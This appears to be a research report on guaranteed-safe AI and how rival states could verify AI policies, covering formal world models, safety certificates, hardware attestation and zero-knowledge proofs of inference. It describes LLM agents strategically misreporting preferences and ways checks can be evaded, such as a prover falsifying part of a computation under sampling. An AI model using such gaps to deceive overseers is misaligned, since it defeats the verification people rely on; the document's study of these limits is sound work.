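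Agents can also lie for the people they represent. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) has agents submit ranked lists to procedures that assign places, as in school admissions. Under the "Boston" procedure, schools give priority to applicants who rank them first, so an applicant can gain by ranking an overcrowded favourite lower. Agents that knew everyone's preferences and the number of places were able to exploit this. Under a more complicated procedure, agents that misreported often ended up worse off than if everyone had been honest. A coalition shouldn't count on such mistakes, since more capable models will probably make fewer of them.

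Another weakness of simulated mediation is that the AI disputants may reach only a "surface-level consensus", as they sometimes did in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two governments could rehearse a negotiation with such agents to find obstacles early, but they shouldn't treat an agreement between the agents as a forecast of their own negotiation.

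### The six teams in Dalrymple's programme

The six teams that Dalrymple's programme funded for its sociotechnical work address several of these problems. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads a project on using voting theory to aggregate safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on deliberative specifications and the infrastructure for them. Konya and colleagues drew on Ovadya's earlier work for their dialogues and their search for statements that bridge divisions. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute are building up research on better formal models of society, which a world model needs wherever a policy affects institutions as well as physical infrastructure.

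The other projects concern AI that follows the law, the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI, and privacy-preserving verification. Dalrymple's call set March 2025 as the starting date and listed mathematical theories, algorithms and strategic insights among the possible results.

Brill's subject matters to rivals because the rule for combining safety limits affects what they report. Suppose country A would ideally accept a 2% risk of a blackout and country B only 1%. If the rule averages the two limits, honest reports give 1.5%, but B can report 0% and get the 1% it wants. If the stricter limit always applies, B gets 1% by reporting honestly, and no false report from A can raise the limit. But A has to accept B's lower limit, and B can still block every policy, as it can with merged models.

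### From citizens to officials with instructions

Citizens in these experiments had little to gain by lying, whereas an official would have instructions, a government to report to and possibly a career at stake. Tessler and colleagues say in the original study that participants must be ready to contribute in good faith. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, mention bad faith as a complication for AI that assists professional mediators.

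The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, apparently because minorities had criticised the first draft. Those citizens presumably criticised what they disliked, but such an official could object strongly even to an acceptable draft in order to get a more favourable one next.

The voting rule also fails when there are only two voters and they prefer different drafts, because the vote is tied. It can only discard a draft if both prefer another. Two states would therefore need to report how strongly they prefer each option, as in Nash's bargaining rule. Tessler and colleagues avoided such a method partly because participants could exaggerate how strongly they felt. Adding neutral countries as voters would break the ties, but would also let those countries decide the outcome.

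The changes of opinion are the findings least likely to carry over to negotiations between governments. Even if an official could be persuaded in an hour, as a citizen can, the official would still have to convince a ministry. Support among peacebuilders predicts equally poorly what hostile governments would accept.

The drafting help should carry over better. Officials also need translations, clear summaries and lists of where two texts differ, and today's models are far more capable than those in the early studies. The safeguards that Konya and colleagues used, such as separate preparation and joint review, should also carry over better, because they don't depend on the participants being honest or friendly. Steering is harder to predict. Government lawyers would read a short treaty more carefully than volunteers read a five-minute chat, but they might miss a slight bias spread across thousands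 of formal requirements.

Writing an agreement in formal language would also test it much harder than a vote on prose, because people who endorse the same sentence can disagree on every detail it leaves open. At least 92% of each group of peacebuilders endorsed an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. To turn "ceasefire" into a desideratum, they would have had to specify which armed groups it covers, what hour it starts, whether a surveillance drone violates it, and how many violations end it.

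Researchers could study AI-assisted negotiation of rules without involving any state. They could give two teams secret instructions and conflicting interests, pay them according to the final deal, and have them write a small formal specification with and without an AI elicitor. They could then compare each team's reports with its instructions to count the lies, and run the specification on cases the teams had not discussed to see whether they had really agreed.

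## Engineering: formal world models built so far

Nobody has yet built a world model that two rival states could share. Researchers have designed languages for writing one, worked out certificates for controllers in small models, and modelled a few industrial processes. They have made much faster progress with proofs about software, where AI has reduced the effort required. But a program is far easier to describe exactly than a power grid, let alone a rivalry between two governments, and critics doubt that anyone can model such things accurately enough for a proof to be of much use.

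### A scale for models and proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, calls a system "guaranteed safe" if it has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The model must cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification, and should err towards caution where it can't be exact. The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked, which offers a way to judge how far this work has come. The last column here adds what a rival state could inspect.

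| Level | World model | What a rival could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Nothing explicit |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Its predictions |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people compare with models from science | How well it matches known science |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Every assumption |
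| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Every assumption and the link to physics |
| 5 | None, because the proof covers all possible worlds | The proof |

"Soundly simplify" means the model allows everything the detailed physics allows, and possibly more. Two hostile states would probably need at least level 3, because below that level their experts couldn't find out what they were agreeing to. One system can mix levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of society.

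A second scale ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower levels are kinds of testing, including automated attacks on the system. At level 8, the developers can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour their tests have missed. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read. The paper classifies only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. A third scale ranks specifications from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete description of everything people might want). Dalrymple's elicitors would fit level 5, where AI writes the parts of the specification and people audit all of them.

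A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator is rigorous, but nobody understands the simulator.

The paper also considers a model that is occasionally wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, and a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, it will meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least:

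(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model's chance of error per day, ε, is 0.1%, the chance of no error is 99.3% over a week but only 69% over a year. Short deployments therefore make a mediocre model more useful. The two states would still have to agree on ε, which they can't derive from the model.

### What Safeguarded AI has built

Much of the programme's output so far is mathematics. Engineers describe water with differential equations, equipment failures with Markov processes and deliveries with Petri nets, and a model of a shared grid might need all of these. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams had to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write such models along with specifications, neural controllers and certificates. ARIA wanted the definition as a single document about as long as a dissertation. Ammann's 2026 thesis compares the most ambitious version to Edgar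 Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory on which the database language SQL is based. In that comparison, the programme's work so far corresponds to the theory of databases, and a world model that states could use would correspond to one very large database.

ARIA also offered £14.2 million for the modelling platform and for tools that help people and AI write models together, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Dalrymple asked for version control in his 2022 post. As Ammann describes it, the platform would store models as structured objects instead of text, so it could detect conflicts in meaning. Suppose country A's engineers raise the planned flow through a cable to 900 megawatts, while country B's engineers lower the cable's limit to 800. If the two edits are in different files, a text comparison would find no conflict, but the platform would report that the flow now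 exceeds the limit.

It would also preserve abandoned branches, which helps engineers but could worry negotiators. In the seabed talks, Koh's group could test compromises because other delegations didn't see the results. Rivals would need private branches as well as a shared record. One existing tool is CatColab, the Topos Institute's collaborative environment for formal modelling, which Ammann lists among the works that the programme draws on.

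The programme's research on certificates is easier to illustrate. Suppose a battery is the grid's last reserve, and its charge rises or falls by one unit every hour. The engineers agree only that the chance of a rise is at least two-thirds. They give each charge level n a score:

V(n) = (1/2)ⁿ

An empty battery has a score of 1. From any other level, the average score an hour later is at most:

2/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/2)ⁿ

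So the score never rises on average. Because it is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. If the battery starts with 10 units, the chance that it ever runs empty is at most (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads one of the programme's projects on these certificates. Checking the inequality is easy in this example, but finding a suitable score for a neural network that controls a whole grid is hard. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as the score and check it with a small program.

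In 2023, Kolly and Segerie reported that the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. These figures are for networks on their own. For systems that learn to act over time, model checking was still limited to simple environments.

### Prototypes of physical systems

The programme's most concrete work on a physical process is on the supply of medicines. The start-up HASH leads SAILS, whose team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and then built a library and mathematical models of the processes they described, according to ARIA's programme page. The team is working with industrial partners on tools to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. HASH says it is looking for partners in manufacturing and other supply chains. ARIA's description includes no proved safety property and no certified controller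 in use, so SAILS is evidence that people can model such a process, but not yet that they can guarantee anything about it. The participants also shared an interest in getting drugs to patients, and nobody was negotiating over the model.

Others had wanted a demonstration much earlier. In May 2023, the post *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* proposed building one jointly. In December, *Gaia Network* proposed a "practical, incremental pathway" to the same goal. Dalrymple's timetable, in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, called for a toy version in a game like Super Mario in the third quarter of 2023, followed by a model of a smart electricity grid.

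Neither the game nor the grid model existed when one of the two authors reviewed the post more than a year later. The reviewer recalled that people at the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit, had tried something, but knew of no public result. This lack of prototypes was the reviewer's main reason for not recommending more plans of this kind to policymakers. The reviewer reasoned that somebody should already have built a toy version if it was easy, and that it was important to know if it was hard.

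A commenter who had spent half a year studying infra-Bayesian theory under Kosoy couldn't work out what the Super Mario version was supposed to be. According to another comment, ARIA later included a demonstration in a video game in a funding call.

### The move to cybersecurity

ARIA originally meant to test the approach on physical systems. In April 2025 it was funding nine teams to develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). It planned a further round for computer-controlled physical systems. Applications for the single £18 million machine-learning grant were due by 1 October 2025, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025), but the money later went to verification tools.

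Dalrymple thought he would probably reject every applicant. In ARIA's interview of 28 November 2025, he recalled mentioning this to Ammann and to the agency's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping the selection immediately. Dalrymple wanted to use the toolkit for software, hardware and systems of many AI agents as well. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet.

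In 2026, ARIA dropped the further round on physical systems too. According to its programme page, the round was meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the hypothesis that developers might still keep high-risk AI from the public. ARIA considers that hypothesis falsified, which makes defence against attackers with powerful AI more urgent. Existing projects could finish, and a few might receive extensions.

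As of December 2026, the programme's page still describes the goal as modelling and verifying critical "cyber and cyber-physical systems", and lists energy grids and supply chains among the possible demonstrations. But most of the new money for applications is going to software and hardware security. Eight projects share £22 million, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's cybersecurity call also invites teams to build critical software components, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, in eight-week cycles. The programme ends in late 2027, so it seems unlikely to produce a certified controller for a national grid, and even less likely to produce one negotiated between two countries.

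The change makes sense for ARIA because testing and replacing software is much faster than rebuilding a power station. It also avoids much of the political difficulty. Each proof depends on a threat model, a small world model of what an attacker can do. Two hostile governments could probably agree that an attacker may send any message over a network. They could protect the link between their control rooms on that basis without agreeing on how the grid works or who is entitled to the water.

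### Cheaper proofs of software

Verified software was already practical before AI, but very labour-intensive. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers spent 20 person-years proving that the code does what its specification requires. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers used seL4 and other verified components in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. According to Ammann's thesis, the components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

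AI has greatly reduced the work that formal verification takes. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the proof checker catches their mistakes and makes them try again. The start-up Theorem Labs reports in *lf-lean* a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification in translating material from one proof language, Rocq, into another, Lean. At that rate, 20 person-years of work would take about three weeks, although the speed-up for an operating system could be very different.

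Theorem Labs also avoids writing each specification by hand. People define once how to generate the specifications for a kind of task, and the AI can then complete any number of such tasks without extra human review. This works for translation because every translation must meet the same requirement, that the new version means the same as the original.

A proof about software can establish something quite narrow. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size doesn't rule out such a crash on larger inputs, and it doesn't show that the program computes the right answer.

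Proofs that are easier to produce still help the part of Dalrymple's plan that depends on finding them. But programmers everywhere agree on what a memory error is, and rival states writing a specification for a shared reservoir would lack that kind of agreement. They would have to settle who may go without water, and faster proofs don't help with that.

### Why proofs about code don't validate a world model

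A program can prove things about code by comparing two complete texts, the code and its specification. Checking a world model means comparing a text with reality, so people have to take measurements that a proof checker can't, such as how much water is in a reservoir.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates the limits of formal verification with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that certain flaws in the onboard software wouldn't cause a failure. The tool didn't cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

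The battery certificate has the same weakness. It assumes that the charge can always rise by another unit, but a real battery has a maximum. If the battery holds 12 units and the chance of a rise is exactly two-thirds, it is certain to run empty eventually, after about 2.8 years on average. A checker would still accept the proof that the risk is at most 0.1%, because the proof itself contains no mistake.

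Even proofs about code rest on assumptions about the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

Like Dalrymple's thesis, the paper therefore recommends monitoring the system while it runs, and it adds a simpler backup that takes over when the data contradict the model. In the battery example, a monitor would soon detect that the charge never exceeds 12. Monitoring helps much less with rare events. If a model is wrong about how a rival would respond to a blockade, there may be no evidence of the error until a war starts.

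### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Many objections concern Dalrymple's Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, the assumption that people can write a model that is accurate enough and that they can understand. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post doubted that anyone could use the approach to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which the reviewer considered close to the minimum AI would have to manage to be useful. The reviewer also found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider. The reviewer thought that small prototypes aimed at the main doubts would probably fail and that researchers should therefore try them early.

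*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a design that would make at least part of the factory problem easier. A capable controller runs the system, with a simple, trusted controller as backup. The proof only has to show that for the next two steps the system will stay in states from which the backup could still bring it to safety, not that the capable controller is always safe. If the system is predicted to leave those states, the backup takes over at once. In a factory, the backup might slow every robot arm to a stop before it could reach a worker.

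This answers the objection for accidents on the factory floor, but not for robots that leave the factory with a flaw that appears months later in somebody's home. The model would have to include the homes to cover such flaws.

Biology is even harder to model. One application in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a system that screens DNA sequences before a machine produces them. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

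Ammann replies that a safety proof needs only a bound, not a precise prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair would let the virus in. If no pair would, the proof doesn't have to predict the course of a disease. Ammann accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

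The reply makes the problem much smaller, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson points out that somebody could also use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell, and a proof that the virus can't enter by itself doesn't rule that out. A model good enough to bound harm therefore has to include every important way of causing it, even if it describes each one crudely, because leaving one out seems more dangerous than describing it imprecisely.

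In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes a proof that doesn't require modelling the biology. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can make nothing else. Two rival states could use the same method for other dangerous equipment if they could agree on the list. But the method works only where people can name the safe options in advance, so it doesn't suit a policy for responding to a crisis, which requires actions that nobody listed.

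The disagreement comes partly from different ideas of what the plan promises. Dickson says its supporters hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñe, now ARIA's science and technology lead for the programme, replied that a specification can contain probabilities and that the approach doesn't depend on a rate of zero. This is true of Dalrymple's plan, which uses probability bounds throughout. But a bound of 0.2% is only as reliable as the model behind it, so Dickson's objection about models still applies.

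Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the bounds would be useful. If a model has to allow for everything its builders don't know, it may allow almost anything, and the tightest provable bound on the probability of a blackout could be 0% to 100%. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Someone replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was funding projects that should test the approach. Since then, AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce, which counts against Dickson's prediction that AI would help formal verification only when it was too late. ARIA's cancelled round on physical systems might have provided the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds wanted.

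*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. It argues that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could hardly do in a world that nobody can predict. So if AI is that dangerous, accurate enough models must be possible. But this doesn't show that a model good enough for verification is possible. Dalrymple needs a model that people can audit, and the AI's own model may be unreadable, like MuZero's. A verifier also has to bound the results of everything the policy might do, while an attacker only has to predict the results of one plan that works.

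The paper concedes that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or readability. It proposes keeping the model readable by leaving people's choices open, as Dalrymple also proposed. Ammann adds that the approach is least suited to problems that depend on individual people whose actions don't average out. For a shared grid, engineers can predict the evening demand of ten million households quite well without knowing any of them, but they can't predict the decisions of the two leaders who might order an attack on the grid in the same way. The policy could therefore guarantee only what holds whatever those leaders decide.

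## Verification methods: what each side could audit after the agreement

After two states sign a world model, a list of desiderata and a policy, each has to check whether the other is keeping to the agreement. Each can check the signed documents quite thoroughly, because this only requires comparing texts. Auditing gets harder closer to the control room, where someone has to trust a chip, a meter or a guard.

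The table follows the shared electricity grid example from agreement to operation. Some of these tools exist today, while others are proposals or early prototypes.

| Link | What a rival could check | Tool | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Every edit and approval | Linked file fingerprints | Why an engineer chose a number |
| Desiderata | Whether the wording is still the approved one | Linked file fingerprints | Whether the wording covers what people meant |
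| Utilities | Whether a party changed them after seeing the policies | Sealed commitment | Whether they were honest to begin with |
| Choice of policy | Whether the solver picked the best one on the list | Rerun of the solver | Policies that nobody trained |
| Random draw | Whether the number is genuine | Public beacon | Collusion among the beacon's operators |
| Safety proof | Whether the proof is valid | Each side's own checker | Errors in the model |
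| Deployed program | Whether it matches the proved policy | Independent compilation | Rounding and translation errors |
| Hardware | Whether the chip runs that program | Attestation, recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs | Physical attacks, commands changed afterwards |
| Sensor data | Whether independent readings agree | Duplicate meters | Tampering at the meter |
| Fit with reality | Whether events match the model's predictions | Statistical alarm | Rare events |

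### The documents and the draw

Countries A and B can protect the edit history with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing a single comma changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If each new version of the world model includes the previous version's hash, the latest hash depends on the whole history, so the countries only have to record that one hash when they sign. If their copies of the history later differ, anyone can check which one matches the signed hash.

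The same record covers the desiderata, so B can check whether the rule about the farming region still has the wording B approved and see who changed it when the modellers split the region into three. But the record doesn't show why an engineer chose a particular failure rate, so this check can miss a planted error.

The bargaining solver also needs each country's utility function, which a government may want to keep secret during the talks. The government could publish only a hash of the function, with a long random number mixed in so that its rival can't find the function by trying likely candidates. After the solver has run, the government reveals the function and the random number, and anyone can check that they match the hash. This shows that the government didn't change its stated preferences to suit the policies on offer, although it may have misreported them from the start.

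Once the scores are public, either country can rerun the solver. For Nash's rule, there is a shortcut that avoids repeating the search. Let a and b be the two countries' gains over the disagreement point under the chosen outcome, and x and y their gains under some other policy on the list. The choice was correct if, for every policy:

x/a + y/b ≤ 2

If this holds for every policy, it also holds for every lottery between them. Two positive numbers that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most 1, so no alternative has a larger product of gains than the chosen outcome. In the control-room example, the policies were worth (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4), and the coin toss was worth (5, 5). Suppose failure is worth nothing to either country. Dividing each country's gain from a policy by its gain from the toss, then adding the two results, gives 2, 2 and 1.6 for the three policies, so the toss was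 the correct choice.

This test covers only the policies on the list. If B suspects that A's engineers left out a better policy, B has to train it at its own expense. Others can then check B's claim without trusting B. If the new policy passes the safety check and violates the inequality, the solver's choice was not the best available.

If the outcome is a lottery, the countries also have to check the draw. For this they can use a random beacon, which publishes a new random number at regular intervals. In drand, the beacon that Dalrymple named in 2022, each participating organisation holds one share of a secret key and uses it to sign the current round number. Once enough organisations have signed, anyone can combine the partial signatures into a complete one. Only one complete signature is valid for each round, so the organisations can't pick one that suits them. The random number is the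 hash of this signature, and anyone with the public key can check it, even years later.

Suppose 20 organisations take part and any 11 shares are enough to produce the beacon's number. Eleven organisations would have to collude to learn a number early, and 10 would have to withhold their shares to stop the beacon. A government that fears collusion could ask that both countries also seal a secret number in advance and later add it to the beacon's. Nobody could then predict the result without both secret numbers. A country could still refuse to reveal its number once it saw it was about to lose, so the agreement should count a refusal as a loss.

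### Why certificates suit parties that distrust each other

Finding a proof can be extremely hard even when checking it is easy. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 works.

Because the checking program in Dalrymple's plan is small and simple, each country can write its own and run it on its own computers. This lets a country with no advanced AI audit the policy of a country that leads the field, which few other methods in the table allow. A false proof passes only if both checkers have a flaw that allows it. The two programs would still share the definition of the proof language, so mathematicians from both sides should examine that definition before anyone writes code.

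In his thesis, Dalrymple describes the programme's languages and checkers as the platform for a global mechanism in which many actors "verify certificates from each other's AI systems" to confirm compliance with international norms. He ruled out patents on this part of the work unless their owners promised not to use them aggressively. Without such a promise, a foreign company might forbid a government to run a checker, so the government could hardly rely on it.

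Exact proofs may be infeasible for some policies, so Dalrymple also considers a weaker kind of certificate, which records a run of a randomised algorithm. The auditor confirms that every step was valid and that the random numbers came from a public beacon. If a policy fails in 1% of situations, a test of 100 random situations misses the problem 37% of the time, so a country that could choose its own random numbers would need about three attempts to get a clean result. With the beacon's numbers, it gets one attempt per round, and a test of 1,000 situations would miss the problem only about 0.004% of the time. The auditor should also count the attempts, because the country could make a trivial change to the policy and try again in the next round.

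Any error in the world model carries over into a proof based on it, and two honest checkers will still both accept the proof if it is valid. Dalrymple calls the models the "root of trust" for certification and therefore wants teams of people to audit them.

### From the proved policy to the running program

A certificate describes a mathematical function, but a control room runs a program on a chip, and the program's results can differ from the function's because computers round numbers. Rounding can also make the result depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, so adding 0.4 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. Chips don't all add in the same order, and in a close decision the rounding could determine whether a floodgate opens.

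Dalrymple's thesis lists as a stretch goal a tool that would turn a verified network into a program, with high assurance that the program computes exactly the verified function. Without such a tool, the countries could prove that the policy remains safe even if all its outputs are slightly off.

The developers could also deploy a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, for which every correctly working computer gives the same answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines such versions of several language models. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the whole-number version's next token (a word or part of a word) matches the original's at 86% of positions. For two newer models, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the originals. The versions are about equally capable, but their outputs can differ, so the developers would have to prove the safety of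 the whole-number version itself.

To check the program file, each country can compile the agreed source code independently. If the build is fully reproducible, both countries get a file with the same hash, which they can compare with the hash of the file in the control room. However, the control room computer reports the hash of its own file, and the computer's owner may have altered it to report a false one.

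### Trusting the chip

Hardware attestation addresses this problem. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the chip loads a program, it hashes the program and signs the hash together with a fresh random number from the auditor, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

Modern processors and some AI chips already offer this, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 meeting on the assurance and verification of AI development. The research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the meeting for more than 100 researchers and engineers. According to the summary, an auditor still has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and their handling of the keys. The summary adds that protection against sophisticated physical attacks is usually limited, and that current versions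 typically don't suit the largest models, whose weights (the learned numbers in the network) take up several terabytes.

Nvidia excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what it promises for its H100 chip, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes. A company that rents a server may accept this gap. But Country B would have to worry about A's intelligence service, which has the chip in its own building, with expert staff and plenty of time. If the manufacturer is also in A, A's government might be able to force it to hand over the keys.

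ARIA commissioned a study of stronger hardware, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which Dalrymple and Ammann co-wrote. It proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can sign statements about the AI chip's work. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, the device erases the keys, and it could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The design would be public, and experts from rival states would take sample devices apart to check that they match it.

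The guarantee processors would issue receipts that reveal as little as possible. Suppose three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to a training run with a limit of 10. Their receipts add up to 9, but the system could report only that the total was below 10. A rival would learn that the run stayed within the limit, but not how the engineers trained the model. After deployment, a receipt could confirm that the model running is one that passed an agreed evaluation, or that certain safeguards were switched on.

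Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but say it could take several years to develop. Dalrymple originally imagined devices that would enforce agreed rules without reporting to anyone, so no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible at first, because many safety properties can't yet be defined precisely enough for a chip to check, and because nobody could justify so much trust in a new device. Early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, so inspectors would have to know where the chips are.

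A quicker option is to measure a data centre with analog sensors, for example by recording its power consumption. According to the workshop summary, such measurements are more robust against some kinds of manipulation by a state that controls the building, and signed statements from the chips inside would probably not be enough alone. The measurements are also coarse, which protects commercial secrets. They might show that a data centre is training a model rather than using one, but they couldn't show which version of the grid policy is running.

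### Recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs

If both countries own a policy, B can avoid much of the hardware problem by feeding the logged observations into its own copy and comparing the resulting actions with those in A's log. Checking everything takes about as much computation as running the policy a second time, but B can reduce this by checking a random sample. Rounding differences complicate the comparison, but it is still useful. *DiFR* (2025), a study of this method for language models, reported that 300 output tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that a provider had compressed a model's numbers to 4 bits.

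An auditor can't check an AI system that a country keeps secret by rerunning it, because that would require the weights, the full input and the random seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes this point about commercial models. A zero-knowledge proof can instead convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them, and then proves that these weights produced a particular output.

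Such proofs are possible because an auditor can check a long calculation at random points. Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the owner says that table M times table N equals table P. The auditor picks a random column of numbers r and tests whether:

M × (N × r) = P × r

For tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, multiplying M and N the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications, while this test takes 3 million. If P is wrong anywhere, a column of random numbers drawn from a large enough range will almost certainly reveal the error. Modern proof systems express the whole computation as equations that an auditor can test in a similar way, and add further cryptography to hide the numbers.

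The time needed to produce the proofs has fallen quickly. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* reports that it dropped from 3,600 seconds per token to 1.5 seconds in three years for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Proving time still depends heavily on the method and hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 with only 16 tokens of text, using ordinary processors.

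Systems for larger models have improved too. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) provides measurements of zkLLM, an older system. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify requirements on the pace of AI development. The figures for FlashProve in the table come from Solberg, who built the competing system Sable.

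| System | Model | Speed of proving | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion active per token | About 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Proving a computation with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as performing it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Checking a proof is much faster. The Sable proof in the table takes 19 seconds to check on a single processor core, and *Towards Verifiable AI* reports 2.4 seconds for a zkLLM proof. Sable and FlashProve also have drawbacks that would matter to states. Solberg warns that Sable could leak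 secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. A standard FlashProve proof hides the weights but checks only one token, although an optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard.

These overheads may be affordable for a policy that makes few but important decisions. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If a grid policy of that size made one such decision every minute, a year of proofs would cost about $34,000, and two graphics processors could keep up. A company that answers millions of requests a day would pay far more. Each proof would arrive a minute and a half after its decision, so it would deter cheating but couldn't prevent a false command unless the floodgates waited for it.

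Song reduces the work of proving a computation by proving only random samples of it. With the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering this tolerance to just under 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. Sampling works well against a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, because the substitution affects the entire computation. But a hostile state might need only one false command in a year, which sampling could miss. B should therefore insist on a complete check of any command that could open a floodgate, and sample the rest.

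*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a protocol that needs even less computation, taking about 6 milliseconds to commit to a computation and 12 to check it. But it replaces standard cryptographic assumptions with "separability assumptions" about the models. Two governments with a lot at stake would probably accept the extra computation to get a stronger proof based on standard assumptions.

These proofs establish only that a particular model produced an output, not that the model is safe. Showing that it is also safe requires a safety certificate that refers to the same committed weights as the proof of computation. If the weights are secret, A also has to show that it holds a valid certificate without revealing the network the certificate describes. Since the checker is a small program, A could in principle run it inside a zero-knowledge proof.

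Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham lead the project on privacy-preserving verification in Dalrymple's programme, together with Yang Zhang of the CISPA research centre in Germany. The University of Birmingham's *Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification* lists the project's dates as April 2025 to September 2026. At the May workshop, researchers from Birmingham discussed proving other properties of a model, such as how much computation went into its training.

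Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving a challenge of 512 tokens took from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking the proof took less than half a second. A full training run can involve trillions of tokens, so an auditor could challenge only a tiny part of it.

Even a perfect proof of computation doesn't show what happens to the output. A could run the agreed policy, prove that it did, and then send the turbines a different command. Song says the proofs in *FlashProve-Next* show possession of a valid record of a computation, not which machine did the work. B therefore also needs evidence from the dams and power lines.

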